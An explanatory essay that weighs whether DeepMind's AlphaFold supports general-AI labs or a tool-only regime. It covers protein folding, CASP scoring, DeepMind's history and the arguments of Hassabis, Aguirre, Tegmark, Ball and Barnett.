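# Does AlphaFold vindicate general-AI labs over tool-only development?

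## AlphaFold, DeepMind and the idea of tool AI

AlphaFold is a series of AI programs that predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Google's London laboratory DeepMind built them, and in 2024 two of the people behind them shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold does a single task at a user's request, so it is often cited by people who want AI development to stay with specialised tools and stop short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. But DeepMind's founders started the company to build AGI, and defenders of that goal count AlphaFold among the results of pursuing it.

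### Protein structure and the Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in about 20 kinds. Chains run from tens of amino acids to several thousand, and each one folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does in the body, so a researcher who wants to block a protein with a drug, or to see how a mutation breaks it, needs to know its shape. Researchers can easily read the order of the amino acids off the gene, but the shape is hard to determine.

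Protein structure prediction means computing a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Researchers had been trying to do this since the 1970s with modest success, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures* (2024), the announcement of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. One obstacle is the number of possible shapes, which DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis puts at roughly 10^300 for an average protein in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with a Google colleague. Trying them one by one would take a computer longer than the age of the universe.

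The alternative is to measure the structure. In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, pass X-rays through it and work out the structure from the pattern of scattered rays. In cryo-electron microscopy, they freeze many copies of the molecule, take images of them and combine the images. Both methods need expensive equipment and a good deal of luck with the sample, and a single structure can take months or years.

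Since 1971 structural biologists have deposited their results in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of experimentally determined structures. It grew slowly, from 13 protein structures in 1976 to 437 in 1990 and 11,560 in 2000, according to RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics*. wwPDB's *PDB Reaches a New Milestone* (2026) reports that the whole archive had 250,441 entries by March 2026. It released 17,589 entries in 2025, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services*. Biologists know the sequences of about 200 million proteins, and at the 2025 rate they would need more than 11,000 years to determine all their structures. In practice it would take longer, because many entries are further structures of proteins already in the archive.

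The PDB also matters to the argument about AlphaFold because AlphaFold learned from it. Hassabis told Manyika that the roughly 150,000 known structures were "just about enough data" for the program to pick up the regularities in how proteins fold.

### CASP and the GDT score

Since 1994, a group of computational biologists has run a blind test every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). The test is blind because anyone can claim to predict structures that are already in the archive. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have just solved or are about to solve, and the laboratories keep the results confidential. Competing groups receive only the sequences and submit predicted structures. Independent assessors, who may not compete in the part they judge, then compare the predictions with the measurements. CASP (2026) reports that more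 than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 models in the 2024 round.

The test also leaves a dated public record of how far each group had got. Few scientific breakthroughs have such a record, and it helps in judging what would have happened without DeepMind.

CASP's best-known measure is the global distance test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and checks, for each amino acid in the chain, how far its central carbon atom sits from where it should be. Distances are in ångströms; one ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the length of a typical chemical bond between two carbon atoms. CASP's *Results Table HELP* gives the formula:

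GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1 is the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1 ångström of their true position, and P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. If a prediction for a protein of 100 amino acids places 50 within 1 ångström, 70 within 2, 90 within 4 and 98 within 8, its score is (50 + 70 + 90 + 98) / 4, or 77. An amino acid that misses by 9 ångströms lowers the score no more than one that misses by 90, so a single loose end of the chain does not ruin the score of an otherwise good prediction.

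John Moult, who co-founded CASP, has informally treated a score of about 90 as competitive with experiment. But the score is based on only one atom per amino acid and ignores the side chains, which stick out from the backbone and often bind other molecules. CASP scores side chains separately.

### The three AlphaFolds and the company behind them

AlphaFold 1 entered CASP in 2018 and predicted the overall fold of single protein chains, often getting the general shape right but less often the details. AlphaFold 2, which competed in 2020, predicts the positions of a protein's individual atoms, and for many proteins its accuracy rivals that of a laboratory measurement. DeepMind later used it to predict structures for virtually all of the 200 million known proteins and put them in a free database. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including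 DNA, RNA and potential drugs. The Nobel committee recognized AlphaFold 2 in 2024, when Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work with him, shared half of the chemistry prize "for protein structure prediction". David Baker of the University of Washington received the other half for designing new proteins.

In 2020 Moult called protein folding "largely solved", a more cautious claim than the common one, which Hassabis also makes, that AlphaFold "solved" it. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* points out that even Moult's claim applies to a particular benchmark. AlphaFold 2 gives a static snapshot, but many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and those changes remain hard to predict. It also remains hard to predict how antibodies bind to their targets, which CASP calls a major failure area for current methods.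 The achievement whose origins are in dispute is still substantial, but it is narrower than a complete account of how proteins behave.

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. DeepMind developed the first two versions of AlphaFold as a Google subsidiary, and the third came after the merger.

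Hassabis was DeepMind's chief executive until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over running the laboratory. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reported the change alongside a series of departures and Google's struggle to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. At about the same time, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team. Hassabis told staff in a message that Google published (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*) that he had been working towards AGI his whole life and felt it was "close at hand".

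DeepMind aimed to build AGI from the start. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) quotes its mission as "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else." Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as other companies that began with AGI as their goal. All four are general-AI labs, meaning organisations whose stated aim is to build AGI, whatever else they make on the way.

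### AGI, tools and agents

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. One test he suggests is to train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Aguirre's definition of "full" AGI is more demanding, since the system must match or beat top human experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, which no single person can do. His definition also requires the system to act independently. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and he considers a system that lacks any one of them a different kind of system.

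An agent is an AI system that plans and takes many steps by itself to reach a goal. The contrast between agents and tools goes back to *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), in which Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the institute, a charity concerned with AI risk, for neglecting the distinction. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one, and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. By that test AlphaFold is plainly a tool, because it returns a predicted protein structure with an estimate of how far to trust each part, and a biologist decides what to do next.

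Karnofsky distinguishes tools from agents by what a program does with its answer, regardless of how broad the program is. He thought an AGI could run as a tool, and that this would be far safer than running it as an agent. In the argument over AlphaFold, "tool AI" usually refers more narrowly to AI that developers build for people to use on a bounded task and that does not pursue its own goals across many domains. Aguirre's usage falls between the two, since he would count fairly general systems as tools if people had guaranteed control over them. AlphaFold counts as tool AI under all three definitions. Aguirre's table of AI types lists it as narrow AI, alongside chess programs and image recognition.

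A tool-only regime is a law, treaty or norm that permits tool AI and forbids AGI, or withholds support from building it. Aguirre has proposed a detailed version, in which governments would cap the computing power used to train and run AI systems. They would also impose strict liability on developers whose systems combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, and treat developers of more limited systems more leniently.

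Some writers doubt that such a line would hold. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that users will prefer agents because having a human approve every step slows the system down, and that agents will learn better because they can choose their own data and experiments. If Gwern is right, a tool-only regime would need steady enforcement against commercial pressure. This argument addresses whether the rule could last, but not how much it would hold back science.

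### The dispute

The case for tools is roughly that AlphaFold delivered one of the largest scientific benefits AI has yet produced, and it is a narrow program with no general intelligence and no goals in the world. Society can therefore have much of what it wants from AI without building AGI. Aguirre takes this view of tools in general in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, where he writes that the way to speed up medicine is to give powerful tools to biologists, medical researchers and chemists. The counterargument is that a general-AI lab built AlphaFold, and a world that allowed only tools might have had neither the lab nor the program.

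Both sides are partly right, because "tool" describes the product and "general-AI" describes the organisation that made it. But people tend to conflate four claims when they draw conclusions from this. The origin claim, which nobody disputes, is that AlphaFold came out of a lab whose founders meant to build AGI. The dependence claim is that AlphaFold needed something the pursuit of AGI had supplied, such as techniques, staff or long-term funding. The counterfactual claim is that without DeepMind, an equivalent would have come much later or not at all. The policy claim is that governments should therefore reject a tool-only regime.

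An older discovery shows that a breakthrough can depend on a company without justifying the way its industry is organized. In 1964 and 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, who worked for the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, came across the faint microwave glow left over from the Big Bang. They depended on an antenna that the company had built for satellite communication. Yet a group at nearby Princeton University was already preparing an instrument to look for the same glow, so without AT&T the discovery would probably have come soon anyway. The episode does not settle whether the United States should have preserved AT&T's telephone monopoly.

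The evidence on whether AlphaFold depended on DeepMind being a general-AI lab comes from its technical methods, the careers of the people who built it and DeepMind's budget. The CASP record and what rival groups managed soon afterwards are evidence about what would have happened without DeepMind. History alone can't settle the policy claim, which also depends on exactly what a rule would forbid and how dangerous one thinks AGI is. Aguirre accepts that cures for disease would take longer to arrive without AGI and calls this "a real cost", but he thinks it is worth accepting. Someone who shares his estimate of the danger could concede that AlphaFold would have come years later without DeepMind and still want the rule.

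## The case that AlphaFold vindicates general-AI labs

The case for general-AI labs starts with DeepMind's two-step mission, to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis pitched this as the company's business plan to British venture capitalists in 2010. He later told Stanford University's president that the investors were confused, but that "we really meant it" (McDowell, 2026). By "everything else" he mainly meant science and medicine.

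The big questions of physics fascinated him, but he decided there were too many big questions for anyone to tackle in a lifetime. He thought it better to first build a tool that would help the best experts in every field work faster. If the tool could learn and was general enough, people could apply it to almost anything. On this view, AlphaFold was an early result of a much larger effort to build that tool.

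### From Pong to proteins

DeepMind began with games because they are self-contained, have a clear score and let a program practise as often as needed. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. At the time, researchers had mostly tried this on toy problems. DeepMind started with Atari games from the 1970s. Its program received only the 20,000 or so pixels on the screen, with nothing to identify the bat or the ball.

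For months, DeepMind's program could not win a point at Pong. Hassabis told a Stanford audience that it felt like six months but may have been two. The company was spending its first couple of million dollars, and he wondered whether it had started 10 or 20 years too early. Then the program won a point, and before long it was winning whole games. A defender of general-AI labs can cite this as patience that the AGI goal made possible, since no customer was waiting for the program.

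Go was a much harder test. Traditional chess programs combined experts' rules of thumb with a fast search through possible moves. That approach had never worked for Go, in which every piece has the same value and strong players rely on pattern and intuition. AlphaGo first learned from human experts' games which moves were plausible. It then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and used what it had learned to search only the most promising lines of play. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in Seoul. Professional commentators at first took its now famous Move 37 in the second game for a mistake, but about 100 moves later the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place.

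Hassabis had been waiting for an AI system to come up with something new, and he treats AlphaGo's win in Seoul as the signal to turn to science. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) writes that he knew the technology was ready "the moment we won the match in Seoul". *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2024) gives the same sequence and puts protein folding at the top of the list of scientific problems. Hassabis says DeepMind started the AlphaFold project as soon as the team got home. He had been interested in protein folding since his undergraduate days at Cambridge, when a friend used to talk about it obsessively.

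These are a founder's recollections, most of them from after the Nobel Prize. They are good evidence of how Hassabis understands the history, but weaker evidence of cause and effect, including how much of AlphaGo's method carried over to proteins.

### Root-node problems and the three tests

Hassabis looks for scientific problems that are worth solving and that current AI can solve. To find the ones worth solving, he pictures knowledge as a tree and looks for what he calls root-node problems, whose solutions open new branches of research. Protein folding was one, because drug discovery and the study of disease depend on knowing protein structures. Fusion power is another of his examples. He said on Google DeepMind's podcast that cheap, clean energy would help with the climate and let countries desalinate seawater almost anywhere. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's work on science, uses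 the same term in an essay for the hardest bottlenecks in research (Kohli 2026, in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*).

To judge whether AI can solve a problem, Hassabis applies three tests, which he set out in his Nobel lecture (Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*). The problem should involve a space of combinations too large to search by brute force. There should be plenty of data about that space, or an accurate simulator that can generate more. And there should be a clear objective, some quantity to maximise or minimise. If a problem passes, the recipe is to learn a model of the space and then use the model to guide a search towards the objective. He fits both Go and protein folding to this pattern:

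| Test | Go | Protein folding |
|---|---|---|
| Huge space of combinations | About 10^170 possible board positions | About 10^300 possible shapes for an average protein |
| Enough data, or a simulator | Records of expert games, plus unlimited games of self-play | Roughly 150,000 to 170,000 measured structures in the PDB |
| Clear objective | Winning the game | Minimising the protein's free energy |

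The biochemist Christian Anfinsen argued in his 1972 Nobel lecture that a protein takes the shape with the lowest free energy, a thermodynamic quantity that tends to fall as a molecule settles into a stable state. Real proteins fold into that shape within milliseconds despite the vast number of alternatives, a puzzle called Levinthal's paradox. Hassabis concludes that something about the energies of the possible shapes must steer the protein, and that a neural network might learn what it is. In the interview *AlphaFold Changed Science. After 5 Years, It's Still Evolving*, Kohli says that protein folding "had those same characteristics" as the systems AlphaGo had mastered.

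Proteins fit less well than Go does. A computer can simulate Go perfectly, so DeepMind could generate as many games as it liked. It had no such simulator for proteins, and 150,000 examples is few for machine learning. The objective also differed in practice, because DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 mainly to match measured structures rather than to minimise free energy.

The three tests select problems that a specialised program can solve, and general intelligence is not a criterion in any of them. A developer who wanted to build only tools could use all three.

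### What AlphaFold is a "proof point" for

DeepMind's leaders have repeatedly called AlphaFold a "proof point" for AI in science. On the day of the Nobel announcement, Hassabis said he hoped people would look back on AlphaFold as "the first proof point of AI's incredible potential to accelerate ...". Google DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis & John Jumper awarded Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (2024), which includes his statement, also calls AlphaFold a "proof-of-concept". For its fifth anniversary, Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold*, called it "our first major proof point" and a "template" for using AI to speed up all of science. Hassabis's Google colleague Manyika, interviewing him for *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, introduced AlphaFold as the "first proof point" of Hassabis's plan to solve scientific problems with AI.

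Others at the company and in the press have taken up the idea. In *Five years on, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold shows why science may be AI's killer app* (Kahn, 2025), Kohli says that AlphaFold "confirmed the underlying principle and the vision" and that science is the most compelling use of AI. *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hassabis cites AlphaFold as the proof of concept for a "new golden era of discovery", which he expects in 10 to 15 years.

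Most of this argument is about AI in general. AlphaFold shows, about as well as a single example can, that AI can speed up science, but someone who wants only tool AI would agree with that. Defending general-AI labs requires further claims about why AlphaFold came from the lab it did and where the next breakthroughs will come from.

### The argument step by step

People more often imply the full argument than state it. The following version is a reconstruction, mostly from what Hassabis has said:

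1. A lab that was trying to build AGI built AlphaFold.
2. The pursuit of AGI supplied the talent, methods, money and patience that AlphaFold needed.
3. Nobody else was about to solve the problem.
4. Future breakthroughs on this scale will need the same source.
5. A tool-only regime would therefore forgo them.

Premises 1 to 3 are about history, premise 4 is a forecast, and 5 is the conclusion.

Hassabis's story offers some support for each part of premise 2. The Go match supplied a method, and the months stuck on Pong show patience. As for money, Fortune's summary of an interview with him lists how the sale to Google "set the stage for AlphaFold". On talent, the last slide of his Nobel lecture thanks the AlphaFold team along with the teams behind AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, which taught itself Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone. All of this is evidence that DeepMind had what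 the project needed, but much weaker evidence that it had those things because it was trying to build AGI. A rich company with a serious interest in biology might have been just as patient.

The claim that nobody else was close is harder to check, because it is a counterfactual. Hassabis says most people thought the problem was at least 10 or 20 years from a solution, because the data seemed too thin and the right algorithms did not exist. His Nobel lecture charts the best team's average GDT score at each round of CASP from 2006, and he comments that the field had made little progress for a decade before AlphaFold 1. One would expect flat scores and pessimistic experts if rivals were far behind, but one might also see them just before several groups adopted a new technique at once. Deep learning was spreading quickly through many fields in those years.

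The forecast in premise 4 may mean either that general-AI labs will keep producing specialised tools that nobody else would build, or that the next breakthroughs will need AGI itself. AlphaFold is at least an example of the first, but it provides almost no evidence about the second because it is not a general system.

Hassabis argues for the second. In his essay on AlphaGo's anniversary, he describes DeepMind's scientific models as "highly specialized". He thinks limitless clean energy, or cures for diseases that nobody yet understands, will take general systems that can connect different fields and propose new hypotheses. He suggested in an interview that AI might cure all diseases in a little over a decade (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). If he is right, a tool-only regime would forgo major benefits. But that would be equally true if a university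 had built AlphaFold, so the argument no longer depends on where AlphaFold came from.

The word "forgo" also makes the conclusion a little too strong. If other groups would have reached the same results later, a tool-only regime would only delay the benefits. Someone like Aguirre has already said he would accept a delay, even a long one.

### Who makes the argument

Few named people seem to use AlphaFold's origins to argue against tool-only proposals. Most of the material for that argument comes from Hassabis, but he uses it to explain why he is excited about AI. He has even said he would have preferred a slower path to AGI, with more tools like AlphaFold along the way.

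Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, makes a related argument in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate about whether to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Ball says a ban would have to define superintelligence in law, and he expects any such definition to cover systems that people would want. His example is an AI that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and compresses a century of progress in some sciences into five or ten years. He guesses that it will exist by about 2030 without posing the dangers that worry his opponent, Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre. Tegmark replies that a law need not define superintelligence. It could require companies to convince independent experts that a system is safe enough to release, as drug makers must.

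Ball's opening case is entirely about the future benefits a ban would prevent, so it would be equally strong if DeepMind had never existed. This may be why people so rarely make the origin argument explicitly. An opponent of bans who expects enormous benefits from general AI has little need to argue about protein folding in 2020.

### AlphaFold as a small prize

Another reply to advocates of tool AI disputes AlphaFold's importance rather than its origins. It comes from Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. Guy Raveh made the case for tools in the comments on Barnett's January 2026 Effective Altruism Forum essay, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett 2026). Raveh wrote that most of AI's scientific advances seemed to have come from biological applications like AlphaFold, while large language models had caused most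 of the problems. Developers could therefore speed up the biological applications and slow down the language models.

Barnett answered that AlphaFold will do much less for human health and wellbeing than general-purpose digital agents that can replace workers in many kinds of job. He argues that discovery is only one part of medical progress, since somebody also has to develop, manufacture, distribute and deliver each new treatment. In his example, more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because they depended on other industries that did not yet exist, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. For the same reason, he doubts that better medical AI alone could cure cancer or reverse ageing.

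AlphaFold's record gives him some support. More than three million researchers have used it, and Hassabis and colleagues cite an independent analysis which suggests that its users submit over 40% more new experimental structures. That is a large effect on biology, but the effect on medicine is less clear. Kahn reports that scientists have used AlphaFold to identify two existing drugs that might treat Chagas disease, a parasitic illness, but that its overall contribution to drug discovery is still hard to assess. Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet set up to design drugs with AlphaFold's successors, was still testing its cancer drugs in preclinical studies in February 2026, according to Lichtenberg.

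The same bottlenecks would slow general agents. An agent can design a clinical trial, but measuring five-year survival would still take five years. Barnett's best answer is that agents able to do most jobs would also help to build the factories and supply chains, which a protein predictor can't do. This seems right, but the size of the benefit then depends on how soon agents can speed up physical work as well as computer work.

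The reply is also hard to reconcile with the origin argument. AlphaFold gives little support to the labs that produce such things unless it is a major benefit, in which case tools look better than Barnett allows. Someone could believe both that AlphaFold needed a general-AI lab and that AGI will have far larger effects, but then the case depends almost entirely on the forecast about AGI.

Barnett adds that general agents are risky for the same reason they are useful, so developers cannot remove the danger without losing some of the benefit. Many supporters of a tool-only regime would agree and conclude that people should give up some of the benefit. They disagree with Barnett about how much risk a delay would remove. He writes that he would accept a one-year delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by one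 point, because nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime.

His figure is too high, but the comparison is still useful. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, or roughly 600 million in a decade. If AGI would prevent all of these deaths, and we count only the eight billion people now alive, a year's delay would lead to 60 million deaths. To save as many lives, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points (60 million / 8 billion). Barnett thinks that the risk is very low and that delay would do little to reduce it, so on his view the delay would lose more lives than it saved.

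## The reply that AlphaFold needed no AGI programme, and Hassabis's middle position

Advocates of tool AI often cite AlphaFold but say little about who built it. In a talk covered in Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), Max Tegmark called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable" and said that tool AI could give people an inspiring future without it. He asked who in the crowd wanted AI to help cure diseases, and many hands went up. He then asked who wanted AI that would make humanity economically obsolete. Tegmark was assuming that people can have the first kind of AI without the second, which the other side disputes.

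A year later in Lisbon, according to Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, Tegmark sorted AI systems by much the same three properties as Aguirre and gave AlphaFold as an example of the controllable ones, which have only one or two. Emilia Javorsky, a physician who works with Tegmark and Aguirre at the Future of Life Institute, comes closer to addressing AlphaFold's origins. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) writes that "even" DeepMind's AlphaFold succeeded by focusing on one well-defined challenge. She seems to mean that a lab with much larger aims built AlphaFold, but that those aims did not account for its success.

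### Where it came from and what it needed

Inferring that AlphaFold needed an AGI programme because it came out of one is a version of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a thing by its origin. For example, the Hamburg alchemist Hennig Brand discovered phosphorus in 1669 by boiling down urine in the hope of making gold, but making phosphorus does not require believing in alchemy. A century later, chemists were extracting it from bones.

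The same example suggests a reply. Brand got through a great deal of urine, and someone with a more sensible goal would probably have stopped early. An outsized goal can lead people to attempt things they would otherwise never try, even if the goal turns out to have nothing to do with the result. (AGI, unlike gold from urine, may also be achievable.)

If many groups had the same data and only the one pursuing AGI succeeded, it is somewhat more likely that pursuing AGI helped. But DeepMind also differed from its academic rivals in having Google's money, Google's chips and a large staff of engineers. A single success isn't enough on its own to show which of these differences mattered.

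### A narrow program and a public archive

A more direct reply is that AlphaFold does one job and has no general intelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre says that AlphaFold used only about a 100,000th of the computation that went into GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. For AlphaFold 2, the figure is probably nearer a 10,000th, judging by the hardware DeepMind reported and outside estimates for GPT-4. His point still holds, because training AlphaFold didn't require an AGI-sized computer.

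Scientists outside DeepMind had also spent decades producing the protein structures AlphaFold learned from. Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon* describes structural biologists as "effectively mined for training data". AlphaFold also drew on protein sequence databases and earlier academic work, including research by Debora Marks's group at Harvard Medical School, which Scientific American credits with helping to lay the groundwork.

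A defender of general-AI labs can accept all of this. The claim is that AGI research contributed to AlphaFold, and nobody can test that by looking for general intelligence in the finished program. Aspirin contains no dye, but Bayer, which first sold it, was a dye maker, and its expertise in dyes helped it make drugs. The public archive may even help the defenders' case, because every group in the field had access to the PDB, so it can't explain why DeepMind succeeded first.

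AlphaFold could also be narrow partly because predicting protein structures doesn't require broad knowledge of the world. Aguirre concedes that driving looks narrow but takes extensive knowledge of the world to do reliably. He suggests that a developer with a fixed amount of computing power might use half of it to build a general model and half to train that model for a narrower range of tasks. The result would be superhuman in its specialty and have near-human general intelligence. Such tools would depend much more on general-AI labs' research than AlphaFold's small training run suggests.

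Cancer is also harder because, as Transformer points out, there is no Cancer Data Bank, and researchers would have to grow much of the data at the pace of natural ageing. Tool advocates can reasonably conclude that society should pay for more archives like the PDB. AGI advocates can answer that general systems will be most useful where data is scarce, because they can draw on knowledge from other subjects. AlphaFold is little help in deciding between these views, since it worked on a problem for which the data already existed.

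Some defenders of AGI go further and say that without general AI, nobody would know which specialised tools to build. AlphaFold is a poor example of this, because biologists had posed the folding problem decades before DeepMind existed.

### Keeping the people and dropping the goal

Even if AlphaFold depended on DeepMind, it need not have depended on DeepMind's goal of building AGI, because a lab can change its aim and keep its staff and methods. If a government had told DeepMind in 2016 to give up on AGI and carry on with everything else, the researchers would have kept their expertise, Google would still have owned the computers, and protein folding would still have been a good problem to work on.

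Isomorphic Labs is a partial test of this. It split off from DeepMind in 2021 with the narrower aim of designing drugs, and Scientific American reports that some of the AlphaFold researchers moved there. But Hassabis's fellow laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic, another general-AI lab (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). His move is only one case, and people change jobs for many reasons, but it suggests that researchers may follow the larger goal elsewhere if their employer drops it.

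The date of the change matters a lot. A lab that abandons AGI in 2016 keeps six years' worth of recruits, at least at first. If a rule had forbidden the goal in 2010, those people might never have gathered in one place. The argument therefore works well against the claim that DeepMind had to keep pursuing AGI to finish AlphaFold, but is much weaker against the claim that DeepMind would not have existed without the goal.

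### What ambition attracts

That second person has the better case for general-AI labs. Ambitious goals attract people and capital that modest ones don't. A young researcher who wants to understand intelligence might join a lab that promises to build it and then happily spend three years on proteins, but might never have applied to a company that made software for biologists.

Some support for this comes from Javorsky, who is on the other side. She writes that private markets will spend a projected $540 billion on building superintelligence in 2026. The National Cancer Institute, which funds most fundamental cancer research in the United States, had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2025, or 1.3% as much. Javorsky is criticising these priorities, but the comparison also suggests that the promise of superintelligence attracts money on a scale that the promise of better cancer research does not.

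The comparison is lopsided because it sets a whole industry's spending against one public agency's budget. Drug companies worldwide spend more than $200 billion a year on research and development, with no aim beyond selling medicines. Investors in AI data centres also expect to earn money from ordinary products such as coding assistants, even if no one builds a superintelligence.

Companies with narrower aims can raise large sums too. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, which brought its outside funding to about $2.7 billion, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻. It was the largest financing yet for a company using AI to discover drugs. A defender of AGI labs would point out that investors put in this money only after AlphaFold had worked, and for a company run by Hassabis. That is a fair point, because it is harder to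 raise money for a project that has not yet worked.

A hard scientific problem can attract talented people on its own. Hassabis told the video journalist Cleo Abram that he couldn't resist protein folding, which someone had described to him as biology's equivalent of Fermat's Last Theorem. Particle physics attracts thousands of very able people to work on questions with no commercial use. But these goals are also ambitious, so the examples count against only the strong version of the argument, in which the ambition has to be AGI.

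John Moult's account of why DeepMind chose proteins somewhat supports the AGI side. He told Scientific American that the company saw a problem "where they could show whether they succeeded or not in a clean way". A lab trying to prove something about AI has a reason to want a public, blind test, while a drug company mostly doesn't, because it would rather keep a good method to itself. So the wish to build AGI may have affected what DeepMind worked on as well as who worked there, though it is harder to say how much it affected the result.

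### Past benefits and future risks

Even if AlphaFold depended on AGI research, its predictions are already in a free database, and a ban on AGI passed tomorrow would not delete them. A government has to weigh the good that further AGI research would do against the danger it would bring. AlphaFold's past success is relevant to that decision only as a guide to what may come next.

AlphaFold is only one case, and it is quite unlike the systems whose risks worry Aguirre and Tegmark. Its success is therefore not enough on its own to justify backing general-AI labs.

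The AGI side's best response is that slowing AI would delay cures. *The costs of caution*, a Planned Obsolescence essay reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that advanced AI could bring a cure for cancer much sooner than 2200, when people might otherwise expect one. One comment beneath it accepts that some patients would miss a treatment that arrived a few years too late, but compares AI to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses or bacteria more dangerous to study them. Society could do more of that research but has chosen to hold back. Another comment proposes a middle ground between going all in for AGI and stopping AI development, because an amazing future, including a cure for cancer, does not require AGI.

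Aguirre argues that if people build AGI later, once they can guarantee its safety, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards", whereas a rushed attempt could kill us all. The claim about the rewards is true if the wait is short or if future generations count, but it is less true of a long wait. At the present death rate, some 1.2 billion people would die during a 20-year wait, equal to 15% of everyone now alive. AGI would not have saved all of them, and perhaps not most, but "almost everyone" is still an overstatement.

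Javorsky doubts that a lack of intelligence is holding back cancer treatment. By some estimates, she writes, medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, without much effect on deaths from cancer. She overstates this, since the American death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since the early 1990s, partly because fewer people smoke. But if biology, poor data and bad incentives are the main obstacles, as she argues, AGI would bring cures more slowly than its supporters expect, and delaying it would lead to fewer deaths than they expect.

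The tool side also has to show that its own path is much safer. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* gives the example of biological weapons, where narrow capabilities could do great harm long before anyone builds AGI. Aguirre partly agrees. He compares tools to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger, and his answer to whether people can manage powerful tools is "a clear...maybe". He adds that pushing hard on any one of autonomy, generality or capability tends to increase the other two. A government that gave up AGI for safety would therefore still have dangerous systems to control, though probably not ones that could take control themselves.

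### Hassabis's slower route to AGI

Hassabis's preference falls between the two camps. He told the Guardian in August 2025 that he would have liked AI to stay in the laboratory for longer. Crouse (2025), in *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*, quotes Hassabis as saying that leading labs had systems like ChatGPT before OpenAI released it, but held back because of flaws such as hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make with confidence. If the choice had been his, he said, they would have "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that".

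Abram read that remark back to Hassabis in April 2026 and asked what the world had gained and lost. Hassabis said that ideally the best scientists would have worked towards AGI together, in something like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund jointly, and made sure they understood each step before taking the next. He guessed that this might have taken a decade or even two longer, and thought the delay would have made sense given the stakes.

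Meanwhile, the public would not have had to wait for the benefits. Researchers would have built many single-purpose systems like AlphaFold, which could have led to cures, new materials and perhaps new sources of energy.

This position gives tool advocates considerable support. Hassabis, the person most closely identified with AlphaFold, thinks society could have had many of AI's scientific benefits first and AGI much later, which counts against the claim that such benefits require a race. He also volunteers a delay of 10 or 20 years, as long as many of the pauses that critics of AGI propose.

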